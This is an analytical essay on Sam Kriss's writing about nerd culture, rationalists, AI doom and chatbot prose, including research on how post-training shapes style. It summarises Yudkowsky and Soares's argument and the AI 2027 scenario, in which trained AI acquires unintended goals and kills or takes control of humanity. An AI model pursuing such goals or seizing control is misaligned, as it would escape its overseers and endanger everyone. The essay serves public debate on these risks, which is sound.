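# Sam Kriss's essays on AI, rationalists and the San Francisco tech scene

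## Who Sam Kriss is and how he argues

Sam Kriss is a British essayist whose subjects range from the epic of Gilgamesh to reality television. Since 2023 he has written satirical and critical pieces about nerd culture, the online movement of self-described rationalists, the prose of chatbots and the young founders of San Francisco's AI companies. In September 2016 he described a decaying apartment tower in Tokyo for The New York Times Magazine, as the editor Geremie Barmé recalls in China Heritage's *Sam Kriss on his Zombie Era*. He has also written for The Spectator, First Things, Harper's and The Lamp, whose author page calls him a "British writer and dilettante".

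Most of his work appears on Numb at the Lodge, a newsletter on the platform Substack. He opened it on 18 September 2022 with *The internet is already over*, a prophecy of the internet's end that he still calls the newsletter's manifesto. In the first year he published forty-five posts and about 195,000 words. By the third, according to Kriss (2025), in *Three years of apathy, lassitude, and failure*, he was down to seventeen posts, leaving aside a travel series on India, and had just under 45,000 subscribers. These are the essays that bear on AI and the people around it:

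- *All the nerds are dead* (April 2023, Numb at the Lodge), on hipsters, fans and recommendation algorithms
- *In my zombie era* (2 July 2025, Numb at the Lodge), which extends the same theory to streaming and chatbots
- *Against truth* (27 July 2025, Numb at the Lodge), Kriss's case against rationalism and AI doom
- *Why Does A.I. Write Like That* (December 2025, The New York Times Magazine), on the tics of machine prose, which Longreads (2025) recommended to its readers that month
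- *Child's Play* (March 2026, Harper's), a report on young AI founders in San Francisco

### The rationalists and AI doom

The rationalists are a movement that formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, and the forum LessWrong. They want to reason better, and they have long warned of dangerous AI. In *Rat Traps*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Sheon Han traces them to the comments under a group blog on cognitive biases, from which Yudkowsky spun off LessWrong in 2009. Yudkowsky's long series of posts, known as the Sequences, became the community's founding text. Scott Alexander, one of the forum's leading writers, left to start his own blog, Slate Star Codex, which he later replaced with Astral Codex Ten. In his 2024 reader survey, about 35% chose the label "liberal", 30% "social democratic" and only 20% "libertarian", despite the movement's libertarian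 reputation.

Kriss's own portrait is harsher. In a passage of *Child's Play* reproduced by the blog Delight Springs (2026), he writes that rationalists find ordinary understanding so muddled that they would throw out every existing way of acquiring knowledge and start again with Bayes's theorem, the rule of probability that says how far new evidence should change a prior belief. This is a recognisable caricature. Han, who had grown tired of the movement by 2024, complains of its worn-out jargon, notably "Bayesian", and thinks it is turning into a fandom. But the people Han describes also review scholarly books at great length and argue about philosophers of science, which suggests they haven't abandoned existing knowledge.

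AI doom is the view that AI more capable than humans may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. Yudkowsky holds a very strong form of it. The central claim of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that the big AI companies are trying to build something smarter than people at everything, and that success would end life on Earth, according to the summary in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that describes a rapid rise of superhuman AI. Kriss is not the only writer who finds Yudkowsky absurd. A 2025 New Statesman piece said that Yudkowsky is not a serious person and that treating him as one harms everybody.

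### Invention without a label

In *How to read Numb at the Lodge*, Kriss tells newcomers that he sometimes argues at length for things he does not believe, and sometimes hides exactly one lie in a deeply researched essay, which makes his claims harder to test. By his own count, in his third year on Substack he published thirteen straightforward essays, three pieces of fiction, and ten pieces that mixed the two or were otherwise "obnoxious about form".

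The novelist Thomas Peermohamed Lambert, an admirer, collects examples of Kriss's inventions in *The Prophet and the Barbarians*, published in The Metropolitan Review. An essay on population collapse centres on a fictional Victorian political economist, Thomas Hooper Cooper. A polemic about the arrest of elderly protesters contains a long digression on an equally imaginary sixteenth-century theologian, Laurentius Clung. Yudkowsky objected that when a writer mixes fact and fiction without saying which is which, readers can absorb false information and pass it on. Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants a benign chief executive to rule the United States as monarch, called the results "handmade slop". Kriss responded by insisting that Clung was real and citing two further authorities, including the apparently fictitious Blaire G. Smellowicz.

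Lambert defends Kriss by arguing that the two sides disagree about what writing is. Rationalists treat prose as a neutral container for information, whereas Kriss thinks that content comes out of form and that no form is neutral. That explains why a writer might invent a theologian, but it does little to address Yudkowsky's concern about readers who come away believing the theologian is real.

The reputation now affects how people read Kriss's reporting. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Three Best Pieces of Writing About AI in 2026* (2026) treats *Child's Play* as disguised fiction and jokes that even the editor at Harper's might not know which parts are true. But the blogger wrote half in jest and doesn't identify any invented details, so this is only a suspicion.

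### "All the nerds are dead"

*All the nerds are dead* mostly makes its inventions obvious, so it is easy to see how its parts fit together. It begins with a massacre. Kriss writes that about ten years ago "we" drove the hipsters off a cliff, put botulism in their beer and shot the ones who were left, because they were very annoying. When one victim pleads that there is no such thing as a hipster, the killers reply that in that case none of this is happening. The invented story raises the real question of why hipsters, the young urbanites of the 2000s who prized obscure bands and odd beers, were everywhere and then disappeared.

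Kriss then turns to figures. Around the year 2000, he writes, the world held some 50 exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and by 2023 it held around 65 zettabytes, 1,300 times as much. He also writes that the last man to have read everything publicly available was the fifteenth-century scholar Giovanni Pico della Mirandola. These claims are less solid than they look. When Kriss told the story again in 2025, he said only that Pico had *claimed* to have read everything, about a gigabyte in all, and that humanity was now producing that much every thirty milliseconds. That rate yields about one exabyte a year, so the first essay's 65 zettabytes would have taken some sixty thousand years to accumulate. The two figures can't both be right unless the later one covers only written text. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the theory, which requires only that there be far more culture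 than anyone can sort through.

Somebody or something has to sort the material. In the 2000s the best tool was keyword search, which gets less useful as the amount of material grows, so people still had to find things by hand and tell others. That was the hipster's job. Kriss calls the hipster an information-sorting algorithm, though a bad one, because he thinks most of what hipsters liked was awful. In the 2010s the recommendation systems of companies such as Spotify and TikTok took over. They tend to give everyone much the same material while appearing to offer personal choice, and the consumer who suits them best is the nerd.

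Kriss defines a nerd as "someone who likes things that aren't good". In his McDonald's example, a person who stumbles in late for a Big Mac because it recalls childhood is not a nerd. The nerd keeps the boxes from every order, gloats when the company's earnings beat Burger King's, and may not even enjoy the food. Kriss thinks nerds like things because they are there, and care mainly about collecting and itemising them. He jokes at his own expense that an all-consuming interest in medieval literature and mysticism, "a completely random example", is entirely normal. The joke also exposes a weakness in his definition, because the exemption holds only if one already agrees with him about what is good.

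Kriss then cites a 1963 interview in which Andy Warhol said that Pop Art was about liking things, and that liking things was like being a machine because you do the same thing over and over. Kriss calls this the nerd's secret manifesto. He also borrows the French theorist Jean Baudrillard's reading of Warhol's pictures as images without meaning or desire, along with the remark that not everyone has the good fortune to be a machine. *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, by the German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, argues that the culture industry promises people what they want and never delivers it. Kriss says Marvel's superhero films don't do even that, because they arouse no desire in the first place.

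None of this is evidence about cinema audiences. Warhol's answers show that an artist had described liking as mechanical repetition sixty years earlier, and Kriss treats the resemblance as if one had developed from the other. Baudrillard's remark matters more because the forecast depends on it. The reasoning is that if most people are not machines, a mass culture made for machine-like enthusiasts will eventually lose most people.

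Kriss thought nerd culture was already ending in 2023. *Ant-Man and the Wasp: Quantumania* was among the worst-performing and worst-reviewed Marvel films, and the company was cutting its yearly output from four films to three and from four television series to two. Sales of printed books had risen 4.2% while those of young adult novels had declined. He concluded that every nerd would soon be dead. One flop and a year of book sales are weak evidence for such a sweeping claim, though Kriss himself writes in his guide to the newsletter that he predicted the end of nerd culture "accurately".

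The same month, The Bulwark ran a reply that accepted the broad picture but disputed the cause. It attributed the hipster's disappearance to poptimism, a doctrine from music criticism that popular things are good because they are popular. Once critics had adopted it, the reply argued, nobody needed a person with refined taste, and the algorithms merely profited from a change of attitude that had already happened. Nothing in Kriss's essay would decide between the two explanations, since both predict the same playlists.

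### The exchange with Scott Alexander

In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kriss On Nerds And Hipsters*, Alexander wrote that he couldn't unsee Kriss's idea about hipsters. He gave the example of the Beatles. Before everyone knew them, somebody had to go to a dingy bar in Liverpool, notice they were good and say so in public. Alexander is kinder to hipsters than Kriss, who thinks they were mostly bad at this. Alexander thinks real hipsters performed a service and that imitators, drinking the approved cheap beer, stole the credit.

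Alexander objected to Kriss's definition of a nerd as someone who obsessively likes bad things. He had always understood "nerd" to mean someone who likes maths and computers, and "geek" to mean a Marvel fan, but he was willing to accept Kriss's usage. He complained that Kriss never defines "bad" and slides between liking bad things and liking popular ones. He also argued that the definition would include sports fans, who are supposed to be nerds' natural enemies. Sport is bad by the ordinary standards of entertainment, since each season has several hundred near-identical episodes, and its fans memorise statistics and collect cards more fervently than any role-playing gamer. Finally, he questioned why anyone would obsessively like something bad.

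Kriss's own answer is that hipsters and nerds both try to invest their identity in a cultural product, and the amount of competition decides which they become. With an obscure band, it is enough to have discovered it first. Nobody can be the first to discover Star Wars, so someone who wants to be "the Star Wars guy" has to show more devotion than millions of others, by owning the figurine of every minor character and reading all the spin-off novels. On this account, hipsters compete on breadth while nerds compete on depth. This explains why Kriss exempts himself, without any appeal to quality, because so few people care about medieval mysticism that he can be the medieval mysticism guy more or less unopposed.

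Alexander then admitted that he had named his house and his business after things in Tolkien's *Silmarillion*, but would never name anything important after the Marvel films. He wasn't sure why. He thought perhaps Marvel felt engineered to make him like it and buy the toys, and that doing so would make him Disney's puppet.

In a reply that Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Nerds And Hipsters*, Kriss grants that "nerd" has many conflicting meanings and that the two of them mostly agree. He admires how neatly Alexander replaces good and bad with popular and obscure. But he thinks the puppet strings are the right explanation, because Tolkien has literary and imaginative qualities and sport clearly has something too, while Marvel has only the strings. He also allows that building an identity on cultural products is not always a mistake. He thinks it depends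 on "an attention to quality", however unscientific that sounds.

He also revised his definition, saying that nerds like things in a way "orthogonal to quality", meaning independent of it. People can love Shakespeare by studying the plays or acting in them, but someone who puts Shakespeare's face on a T-shirt and a Twitter profile and feuds with admirers of Marlowe, perhaps without reading a line, is more or less a nerd. This revision concedes more than Kriss acknowledges. In the essay he wrote that it was "almost impossible" to be a nerd about anything good, but now one can be a nerd about Shakespeare, and the badness of the object is no longer part of the definition.

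Alexander answers the point about quality with a thought experiment. Kriss had said he would rather read the Mabinogion, the medieval Welsh tales, than Tolkien. Alexander imagines someone translating the plot of *Ant-Man* into terms a medieval Welshman would follow and writing it in the style of the Mabinogion, as the tale of a warrior who could turn into an ant. He asks whether a person of good taste who knows neither original, reading it alongside a dozen genuine tales, would single it out as worthless. If not, he sees a few ways to save the idea of quality. Quality might lie in style and pacing rather than plot, though most English speakers enjoy the Mabinogion in translation or summary. The rewriting might have turned the story into a different and better one. Or quality might come from outside the text, from a work's age or the effort it requires. His cynical guess is that people call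 a competently made thing tasteful when appreciating it takes erudition, which makes it a good marker of class. He admits he isn't emotionally ready to believe this.

The experiment is more clever than damaging. Kriss complained about *Quantumania*'s lame quips, identical-sounding characters, computer-generated fights and camera that doesn't move the way anyone's eye would. He thought the film wasted a promising premise. The Welsh version removes everything he objected to and keeps the premise he half liked, so he could praise the ant warrior and still despise the film.

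Alexander does better against the Shakespeare example. Kriss contrasts deep, respectable engagement with shallow, vulgar engagement, but depth and respectability don't always go together. A sequel to *Romeo and Juliet* in correct period blank verse might be deep but faintly ridiculous, while a dissertation on word frequencies in English plays might be respectable but beside the point. Professors may study Spider-Man as closely as others study Shakespeare. Alexander doubts that the nerd is still a single type once the status of the work, the status of the activity and its depth are considered separately.

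Alexander concedes that he can't defend the differences of quality he feels, while Kriss defends them without a test that a sceptic would have to accept. Some of Alexander's commenters thought both men had started from the wrong premise. One, writing as enchantingacacia, argued that people come to love Minecraft, enjoy talking and thinking about it too, and become "the Minecraft guy" as a by-product, without ever looking for an identity. Alexander called this a good comment, although it is awkward for his own theory as well as Kriss's. Another commenter, Melvin, disputed the chronology. Kriss dates the tipping point to the first *Avengers* film in 2012, but Melvin said superhero films had been at or near the top of the yearly box office since *Superman* in 1979.

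When Kriss returned to the theory in *In my zombie era*, he left out Alexander's breadth and depth. He again described nerds as people who like things simply because they exist, and said their reign was over. He replaced them with the zombie, who consumes the sorting algorithm directly instead of culture, flicking past videos without finishing one or watching a stranger play video games for eight hours. Kriss considers chatbots the pinnacle of this, because he sees generative AI as a device for sifting the whole human archive and finding patterns in it, leaving out the films and songs themselves. He puts the argument in brackets between two monologues by a zombie, and by the end of it the essayist himself wants to eat brains. The zombie then closes the essay by telling him that every new way of using media is incomprehensible to people attached to the old ones.

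## His case against rationalism and AI doom

### "Against truth"

Kriss published *Against truth* on 27 July 2025, less than four weeks after his essay on zombies. Its subtitle on his front page is "Also against rationalism, utilitarianism, AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky in particular". The essay grew out of a quarrel over an imaginary theologian, Laurentius Clung. On 13 July Kriss had posted *The law that can be named is not the true law*, which dealt partly with Palestine Action, a British protest group the government had just banned under terrorism law. This is evidently the polemic about elderly protesters in which Clung appears, and it provoked Yudkowsky's complaint about unlabelled mixtures of fact and fiction.

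Lambert, in The Metropolitan Review, describes the rebuttal in which Kriss defends Clung by citing Smellowicz and one Ander van der Gunk. Lambert doesn't give its title, but it is almost certainly *Against truth*, the only post of that summer with Yudkowsky's name in its heading. Readers who have followed the quarrel will get the joke, but to others the extra citations make Clung look better attested.

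Yudkowsky has nothing against fiction. His fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* teaches rationalist ideas over some 600,000 words. GreaterWrong's *Fiction*, a reference page on a mirror of LessWrong, quotes his maxim that nonfiction conveys knowledge while fiction conveys experience. He also helped to start a genre in which characters solve problems by thinking and the author must give readers enough information to work out the answer first. Kriss's hoaxes come close to that standard. His guide to the newsletter admits that he sometimes hides a lie, and a quick search for Smellowicz would reveal the hoax. But few people who reach an essay through a link will have read the guide.

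Lambert's further defence is that Yudkowsky and Yarvin are unwittingly repeating an argument from the identity politics of the 2010s, which held that writing should above all be sincere and authentic, and that any technique that threatened this was a kind of fraud. Kriss had answered that argument in 2017, when some people held that only black women should write think pieces about Beyoncé, by saying that the "I" on the page is always "a tangle of lies and fantasies and ironies and pretences". This is a good reply to someone who wants writers to stick to their own experience, but Yudkowsky did not ask for that. His complaint is about what readers end up believing, and it would apply equally to a sincere author who got the theologian wrong by accident.

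Utilitarianism, another target in the subtitle, is the doctrine that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. Lambert says Yudkowsky is convinced that rationalism can solve every ethical question, and mentions the thought experiment that best shows what critics dislike. In 2007 Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. He thought the specks were worse. If each speck does a small harm *s* and the torture does a harm *T*, the specks do more total harm once the number of people exceeds *T* divided by *s*.

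The arithmetic is sound, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. One could deny that harms to separate people add up, or hold that torture is worse than any number of trivial harms. The second answer is harder to defend if one imagines a long series of harms between the two, each very slightly milder than the last and inflicted on vastly more people. Somewhere along the series, a tiny reduction in pain would have to matter more than any number of extra victims. Yudkowsky is also a less straightforward utilitarian than the example suggests. He has argued that humans should keep to ordinary moral prohibitions even when breaking one seems to serve the greater good, because they so easily persuade themselves that it does.

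### Bayes's theorem and starting from scratch

Kriss returned to the rationalists in *Child's Play*, his March 2026 report for Harper's. He says they want to discard every existing way of acquiring knowledge and rebuild it on Bayes's theorem. In a passage that the blog Delight Springs reproduces, he writes that the rationalists of the mid-2000s, "armed with the theorem", discovered that a rogue superintelligence threatened all life on the planet, and from then on worried about it above all else. The blogger questioned the word "discovered" by repeating it in scare quotes.

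A small calculation shows what the theorem asks of its users. Suppose that a hypothesis has a prior probability of 1%, and that a certain piece of evidence turns up in 90% of the cases where the hypothesis is true and in 9% of those where it is false. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are true and 90 of those show the evidence. The other 9,900 are false, and 891 of them show it too. So the evidence turns up 981 times, and the hypothesis is true in 90 of those:

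90 / (90 + 891) ≈ 9.2%

The evidence is ten times as common when the hypothesis is true (90%) as when it is false (9%), but the hypothesis began with a probability of only 1%, so at 9.2% it is still probably false. The 1% comes from earlier knowledge, which might be hospital records or a century of observations. Someone who ignored that knowledge and started at fifty-fifty would get about 91% from the same evidence. The 90% and the 9% have to come from somewhere as well. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise 9.2% to about 50%, because the result of the first calculation becomes the prior for the next. Bayes' theorem is therefore a rule for revising existing beliefs, and it gives bad answers to people who start from scratch.

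Kriss is more accurate about the movement's ambition. *The second book of rationality* (2018), a summary of part of Yudkowsky's Sequences, opens with the claim that the question "what should I believe?" always has a right answer, even under uncertainty. Following the economist Robin Hanson, it adds that nobody is entitled to an opinion, only to an honest best effort at an estimate. It claims that even the question of which of six people has a crush on you has a mathematically precise answer, and a reader can find this absurd without misunderstanding it. But the same pages are mostly about motivated reasoning and confirmation bias, and the Sequences acknowledge that probability theory doesn't cover everything that makes it hard for humans to be rational.

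The movement's interest in bias also shows how much it took from existing scholarship. In *Rationalists*, Kleske (2026) describes its founding bet as the idea that people could systematically overcome the errors documented by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kleske, who is critical of the movement, compares its picture of human reason to broken firmware in need of a patch. This comparison supports Kriss's remark that rationalists find ordinary understanding muddled. But the evidence for the muddle came from university psychologists using ordinary experiments, which counts against the rest of his description.

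His description fits present practice even less well. AI 2027, the best-known forecast to come out of this circle, relied on trends in computing power, war games and comments from experts. Bayes's theorem survives mostly in how people talk, as when they "update" on news and attach percentages to their opinions. This habit has faults, since the percentages can be made up, but it is far from an attempt to rebuild human knowledge.

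The history in Kriss's passage is doubtful too. Kleske writes that Yudkowsky launched a mailing list called SL4 in 2001 to discuss superintelligence, eight years before LessWrong, so the interest in superhuman machines came before most of the writing on how to reason. Nottingham, who reviewed *Child's Play* on Substack the day it appeared, was puzzled about what Kriss had in mind. One candidate was *Anthropic Shadow*, a paper arguing that the past makes human extinction look rarer than it is, because nobody survives to observe the worst catastrophes. Nottingham would have been "severely impressed" by an allusion to it, but the paper came out in 2010 and is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. A commenter suggested more simply that rationalists talk a lot about both Bayes's theorem and AI risk, so Kriss assumed that they had used the first to find the second. This is a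 guess, but nothing in the passage points to a better explanation.

Kriss could have made a more damaging criticism of Bayesian reasoning. Bayes' theorem distributes confidence among hypotheses that somebody has already thought of, but it doesn't explain where new ones come from. The physicist David Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, holds that knowledge grows when people invent explanations and then try to refute them, which is different from adjusting probabilities. This matters particularly for AI doom because there is no record of earlier superintelligences on which to base a prior. The prior is therefore largely a judgement about whether the argument for doom is any good.

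### The argument for AI doom

Yudkowsky and Soares make that argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, which *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an encyclopaedia entry, lists as a New York Times best-seller. Bayes's theorem does no work in it. In outline it goes like this:

1. Machines can become better than people at every kind of thinking, and the big AI companies are trying to make them so.
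2. Engineers grow these systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the output improves, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will end up pursuing.
3. Training a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks makes it pursue goals tenaciously, but the goals it acquires won't be the ones its makers had in mind.
4. A superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and would win any conflict over them.
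5. Engineers normally learn from their failures. Here the first serious failure would kill everyone, so there would be no second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must agree to stop anyone from building such a machine. Their argument depends mainly on the claim about goals, which they support with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, so humans came to enjoy sweetness. They later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Nobody could easily have predicted sucralose from the selection pressure alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the gap between what engineers reward and the goals an AI develops to be just as hard to predict, and fatal once the AI is powerful enough.

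*Deep atheism and AI risk*, by the philosopher Carlsmith, traces the attitude behind this in Yudkowsky's writings. Carlsmith calls it a fundamental mistrust of nature, and also of "bare intelligence", and compares it with the outlook of the film director Werner Herzog. In one example, Herzog looks at the severed arm of a bear cub and supposes that a male bear tore it off to stop the mother lactating. Someone with this outlook has no reason to expect a more intelligent creature to be kinder. The claim about goals is much less persuasive to people who think wisdom and decency tend to develop together, and arithmetic can't resolve that disagreement.

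In the Harper's passage, Kriss doesn't dispute any of these steps. He presents the fear of AI as the product of an eccentric movement with a strange theory of knowledge, and leaves readers to draw the inference. The New Statesman used a similar method in its attack on Yudkowsky, noting that Stephen Fry and the singer Grimes had endorsed the book, that the investor Peter Thiel had provided early money for Yudkowsky's institute, and that Elon Musk and Grimes had bonded over a joke about Roko's basilisk. (The basilisk, which began as a LessWrong post, is a hypothetical future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help build it.) These origins and associations may be a good reason to laugh, and even to look harder at the argument, but they don't make its premises false.

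Kriss comes closer to a real objection in *In my zombie era*. If generative AI is a device for sifting the archive of human culture, as he thinks, it is hard to see how it could become better than people at everything, and the argument for AI doom fails at the outset. That was a reasonable description of systems trained only to predict text, but it was never true of machine learning in general. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind gave a program called AlphaZero the rules of chess and no human games. It played against itself and within hours was stronger than the best existing chess engine. Companies now train language models partly in a similar way, by setting them problems in mathematics and programming and rewarding answers that a computer can check. A system that learns this way can go beyond what is in the archive wherever good answers can be told from bad ones. Whether it can do so in fields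 where nobody can check the answer is less clear, and Kriss's objection is strongest there.

Another common response, dismissing talk of extinction as advertising by companies that want their products to sound powerful, has become hard to defend. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes the resignation letter of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Coxon says that the people who make these systems sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that their warnings are not a publicity trick. Duncan's essay attacks the rationalists, accusing them of incubating salvation stories and a fondness for autocracy, so he had no obvious motive to flatter them. The developers' sincerity does not prove them right, as the history of doomsday movements shows.

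Nottingham's main complaint was that Kriss had missed the interesting debate. The day before *Child's Play* appeared, the scientist Michael Nielsen had published a long essay called *Which Future?*, and Nottingham found Kriss's engagement "impoverished and gaspingly shallow" by comparison. Nielsen takes the danger seriously but argues that even a perfectly obedient AI would give people dangerous knowledge, because any sufficiently deep understanding of the world can serve harmful ends as well as good ones. He compares trying to build a safe superintelligence to trying to make matches that cannot start a harmful fire. Societies deal with fire mainly through building materials, inspection and institutions, and he wants similar work on the world outside the AI.

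Nielsen's argument is an example of serious disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, since the risk he describes would remain even if they were wrong about what goals an AI will have. The comparison is a little hard on Kriss, who was reporting on a social scene and had no obligation to settle whether AI threatens humanity. But he chose to explain the origin of the fear to Harper's readers, and his explanation was wrong.

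### AI 2027 and Kriss's own apocalypse

AI 2027 puts dates on a version of this argument. In the scenario, a fictional American company automates its own programming early in 2027, then its research, and has AI far beyond human ability by about the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, the race with China continues and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, which is still somewhat worrying, the company slows down in time and a small group of people keeps control of the AI.

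In March 2026 Kriss remarked that believers in the AI 2027 scenario now thought events were running slower than it had predicted. This was a fair report of the mood. Even the forecaster with the shortest timelines at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 then sharply shortened its forecasts. Its forecasters all now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial and deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

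So the delay Kriss noticed no longer helps a sceptic much. The update also deserves some caution, because its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, and forecasts that move by years within a few months could move back. It also concerns what AI will be able to do, so an AI that outperforms every expert in 2027 would confirm the first step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument but leave open whether it would want anything that conflicts with human survival.

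Kriss imagines humanity splitting, without any war against the machines, into people who hand their thinking over to AI and people who don't. The idea closely resembles *The Whispering Earring*, a short story by Alexander that Nottingham lists among the influences on *Child's Play*. The earring's advice is always better than what its wearer would have decided alone, and it first advises the wearer to take it off. Those who keep it on lead successful, contented lives while it takes over more and more of their decisions, down to the movement of individual muscles. When they die, the reasoning parts of their brains turn out to have wasted away.

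Kriss evidently saw that Alexander shares this fear. He writes in *Child's Play* that Alexander's best case for AI is a superintelligence that would "actively refuse to give us everything we want" so that we keep our humanity, and he contrasts this with the hopes of the young founder Roy Lee. Nottingham, who follows these debates closely, hadn't fully appreciated that this was Alexander's position until reading Kriss's account.

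Kriss's scenario assumes much less than the argument for doom does. The AI needs no goals of its own and doesn't have to be superhuman, only good and convenient enough that people stop deciding things for themselves. This makes the scenario easier to believe, but it is also much harder to test, because he gives no date and doesn't say how much thinking a person must give up to fall on the wrong side of the split. People who left arithmetic to calculators and directions to satellite navigation lost some skill at both, but they could still choose what to calculate and where to go. The earring is frightening because it takes over those choices as well. The superintelligence Alexander hopes for would hold back to prevent that, but people would then be relying on its judgement about how much they should decide for themselves.

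## Why AI writes as it does, according to Kriss

Kriss fears that people will hand their thinking over to AI, and he has a low opinion of its prose. In his December 2025 New York Times Magazine essay, *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?*, he describes the habits of chatbot writing and tries to explain them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which companies train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next.

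### From "Bonkers From My Sleeve" to the tickling Simpsons

Some of the habits were already notorious. Longreads introduced the essay by complaining of em dashes and "it's not X, it's Y" in LinkedIn posts and college essays, and a blog response, *What the New York Times Gets Right (and Wrong) About AI Writing*, adds triplets to the list. Kriss is strongest on vocabulary. In the extracts that *Sam Kriss on AI Writing* (2025) reproduces, he says that chatbots writing science fiction tend to call the protagonist Elara Voss, or Kael if he is a man. Amazon now sells hundreds of self-published books featuring an Elara or Elena Voss, but had none before 2023. He also cites research on "delve", which appeared in about one in 10,000 biomedical abstracts in 2022 and, after a 2,700% increase, in roughly one in 360 by 2024. Machine fiction is also full of ghosts and quietness. When Kriss asked for an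 essay about pebbles, he got 759 words, ten of which were "quiet".

Kriss thinks AI used to be more entertaining. Early versions of GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, produced deadpan humour that nobody had planned. One of them generated the newspaper headline "Spiders Are Getting Smarter, and So, So Loud" for him. He spent several months trying to write a novel with it, called *Bonkers From My Sleeve*, which had a chapter named "The Wetness of the Potatoes" and a recurring character called the Birthday Skeletal Oddity. These are good jokes, but some of the credit belongs to Kriss, a professional humorist who picked them out of months of output.

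ChatGPT was much less funny. Shortly after its launch, Kriss asked it for an extremely funny screenplay of a classic *Simpsons* episode, with lots of jokes. In the script it produced, Homer tickles Bart, who laughs, Bart tickles Lisa, and Lisa tickles Marge. Kriss supposes that the machine had connected jokes with tickling because both make people laugh, so a description of tickling could stand in for a joke. He says that models no longer do this, but that the same structure lies behind nearly everything they write.

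The same idea can also explain the ghosts. Good fiction often leaves things unsaid, and silence and shadows go with that. So when Kriss asked a chatbot for a story about a party, it produced a soft hum of conversation and trees whispering secrets. Kriss calls this kind of mistake "overfitting".

### What training does to style

A language model gives every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word) a probability. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots do not always pick the most likely word, because their makers set a "temperature" that allows less likely ones. This weakens the common theory that AI prose is bland because the machine chooses the most likely word. Raw text predictors also don't seem especially bland, judging by the potatoes.

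The larger change comes with post-training, which turns the predictor into an assistant. Companies first train it on examples of good answers. Then they collect pairs of answers to the same question, have people or other models pick the better one, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones picked.

In *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues measured how each stage of training affects a model's fiction. They had copies of OLMo 32B, which its developers publish from successive stages of training, finish short stories by human writers. On 3,023 stories from The New Yorker, the raw predictor's style varied from story to story about six times as much as the human authors' did. After training on examples it varied 0.84 times as much as theirs, and after preference training about half as much. The raw predictor was also melodramatic, with conflict in about 47% of its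 sentences, compared with 20% in the human endings. By the end of post-training, 7.5% of the model's sentences contained conflict.

This supports Kriss's account of the decline, except that strangeness did not disappear as the technology matured, since the raw OLMo is a recent model. Developers still make wild text predictors and then train most of the wildness out of them. The results don't show whether the raw versions are funny, because Li and colleagues measured variety and did not ask readers for their opinions.

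Single words show the same influence. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had a raw and a post-trained version of Meta's Llama complete 9,853 biomedical abstracts from their first halves. The post-trained version used "underscore" 29 times as often as the raw one. Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Participants chose between pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the words the model overuses and one with few. Of the 4,039 choices left after careless answers were removed, 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of those words.

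That is barely better than a coin toss, but training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In the standard mathematics of preference training, suppose that two answers differ in one feature and that a share *p* of raters prefer the answer that has it. Training multiplies the odds that the model writes that answer, and not the other, by

(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

where β sets how heavily the training penalises departures from the original model. With *p* = 0.524 and β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.6. If 60% of raters preferred the feature, they would rise by a factor of about 58. Real training is messier than this and rarely reaches the mathematical ideal, but the formula shows how a model could end up with a tic that no rater felt strongly about.

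### Is it overfitting?

In machine learning, overfitting means matching the training data so closely that the model performs worse on new cases. A model that had overfitted to *The Simpsons* would probably reproduce an old episode, including its jokes. The tickling script has a different fault, which is that it shows people laughing but contains no comedy. That is closer to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. Kriss's account of what happened inside the model is a plausible guess.

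The best support for Kriss's word, "overfitting", is how often models use the name "Elara". Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models with prompts as simple as "Write a story". At least one of eleven words, including "lighthouse", "Elias" and "Elara", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Elara" appeared in 13.1%, but is practically absent from a collection of 2,700 recent novels. Hamilton and Mimno describe such repetition as overfitting to a small set of samples. They searched the post-training data of one of the models, OLMo 3, and found the eleven words in only 3,053 of its 78,958 stories.

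But a model that merely stuck too closely to its data would use these words about as often as they appear in the data. "Elias" occurs 53 times per million words in OLMo 3's post-training stories and 2,428 times per million in the stories the four models wrote, so something amplified it. The share of stories containing the favoured words rose from 3% in the example-answer stage to 8% in the preference stage and 11% in the final stage of reinforcement learning. This rise may point to the cause, but Hamilton and Mimno leave the question open.

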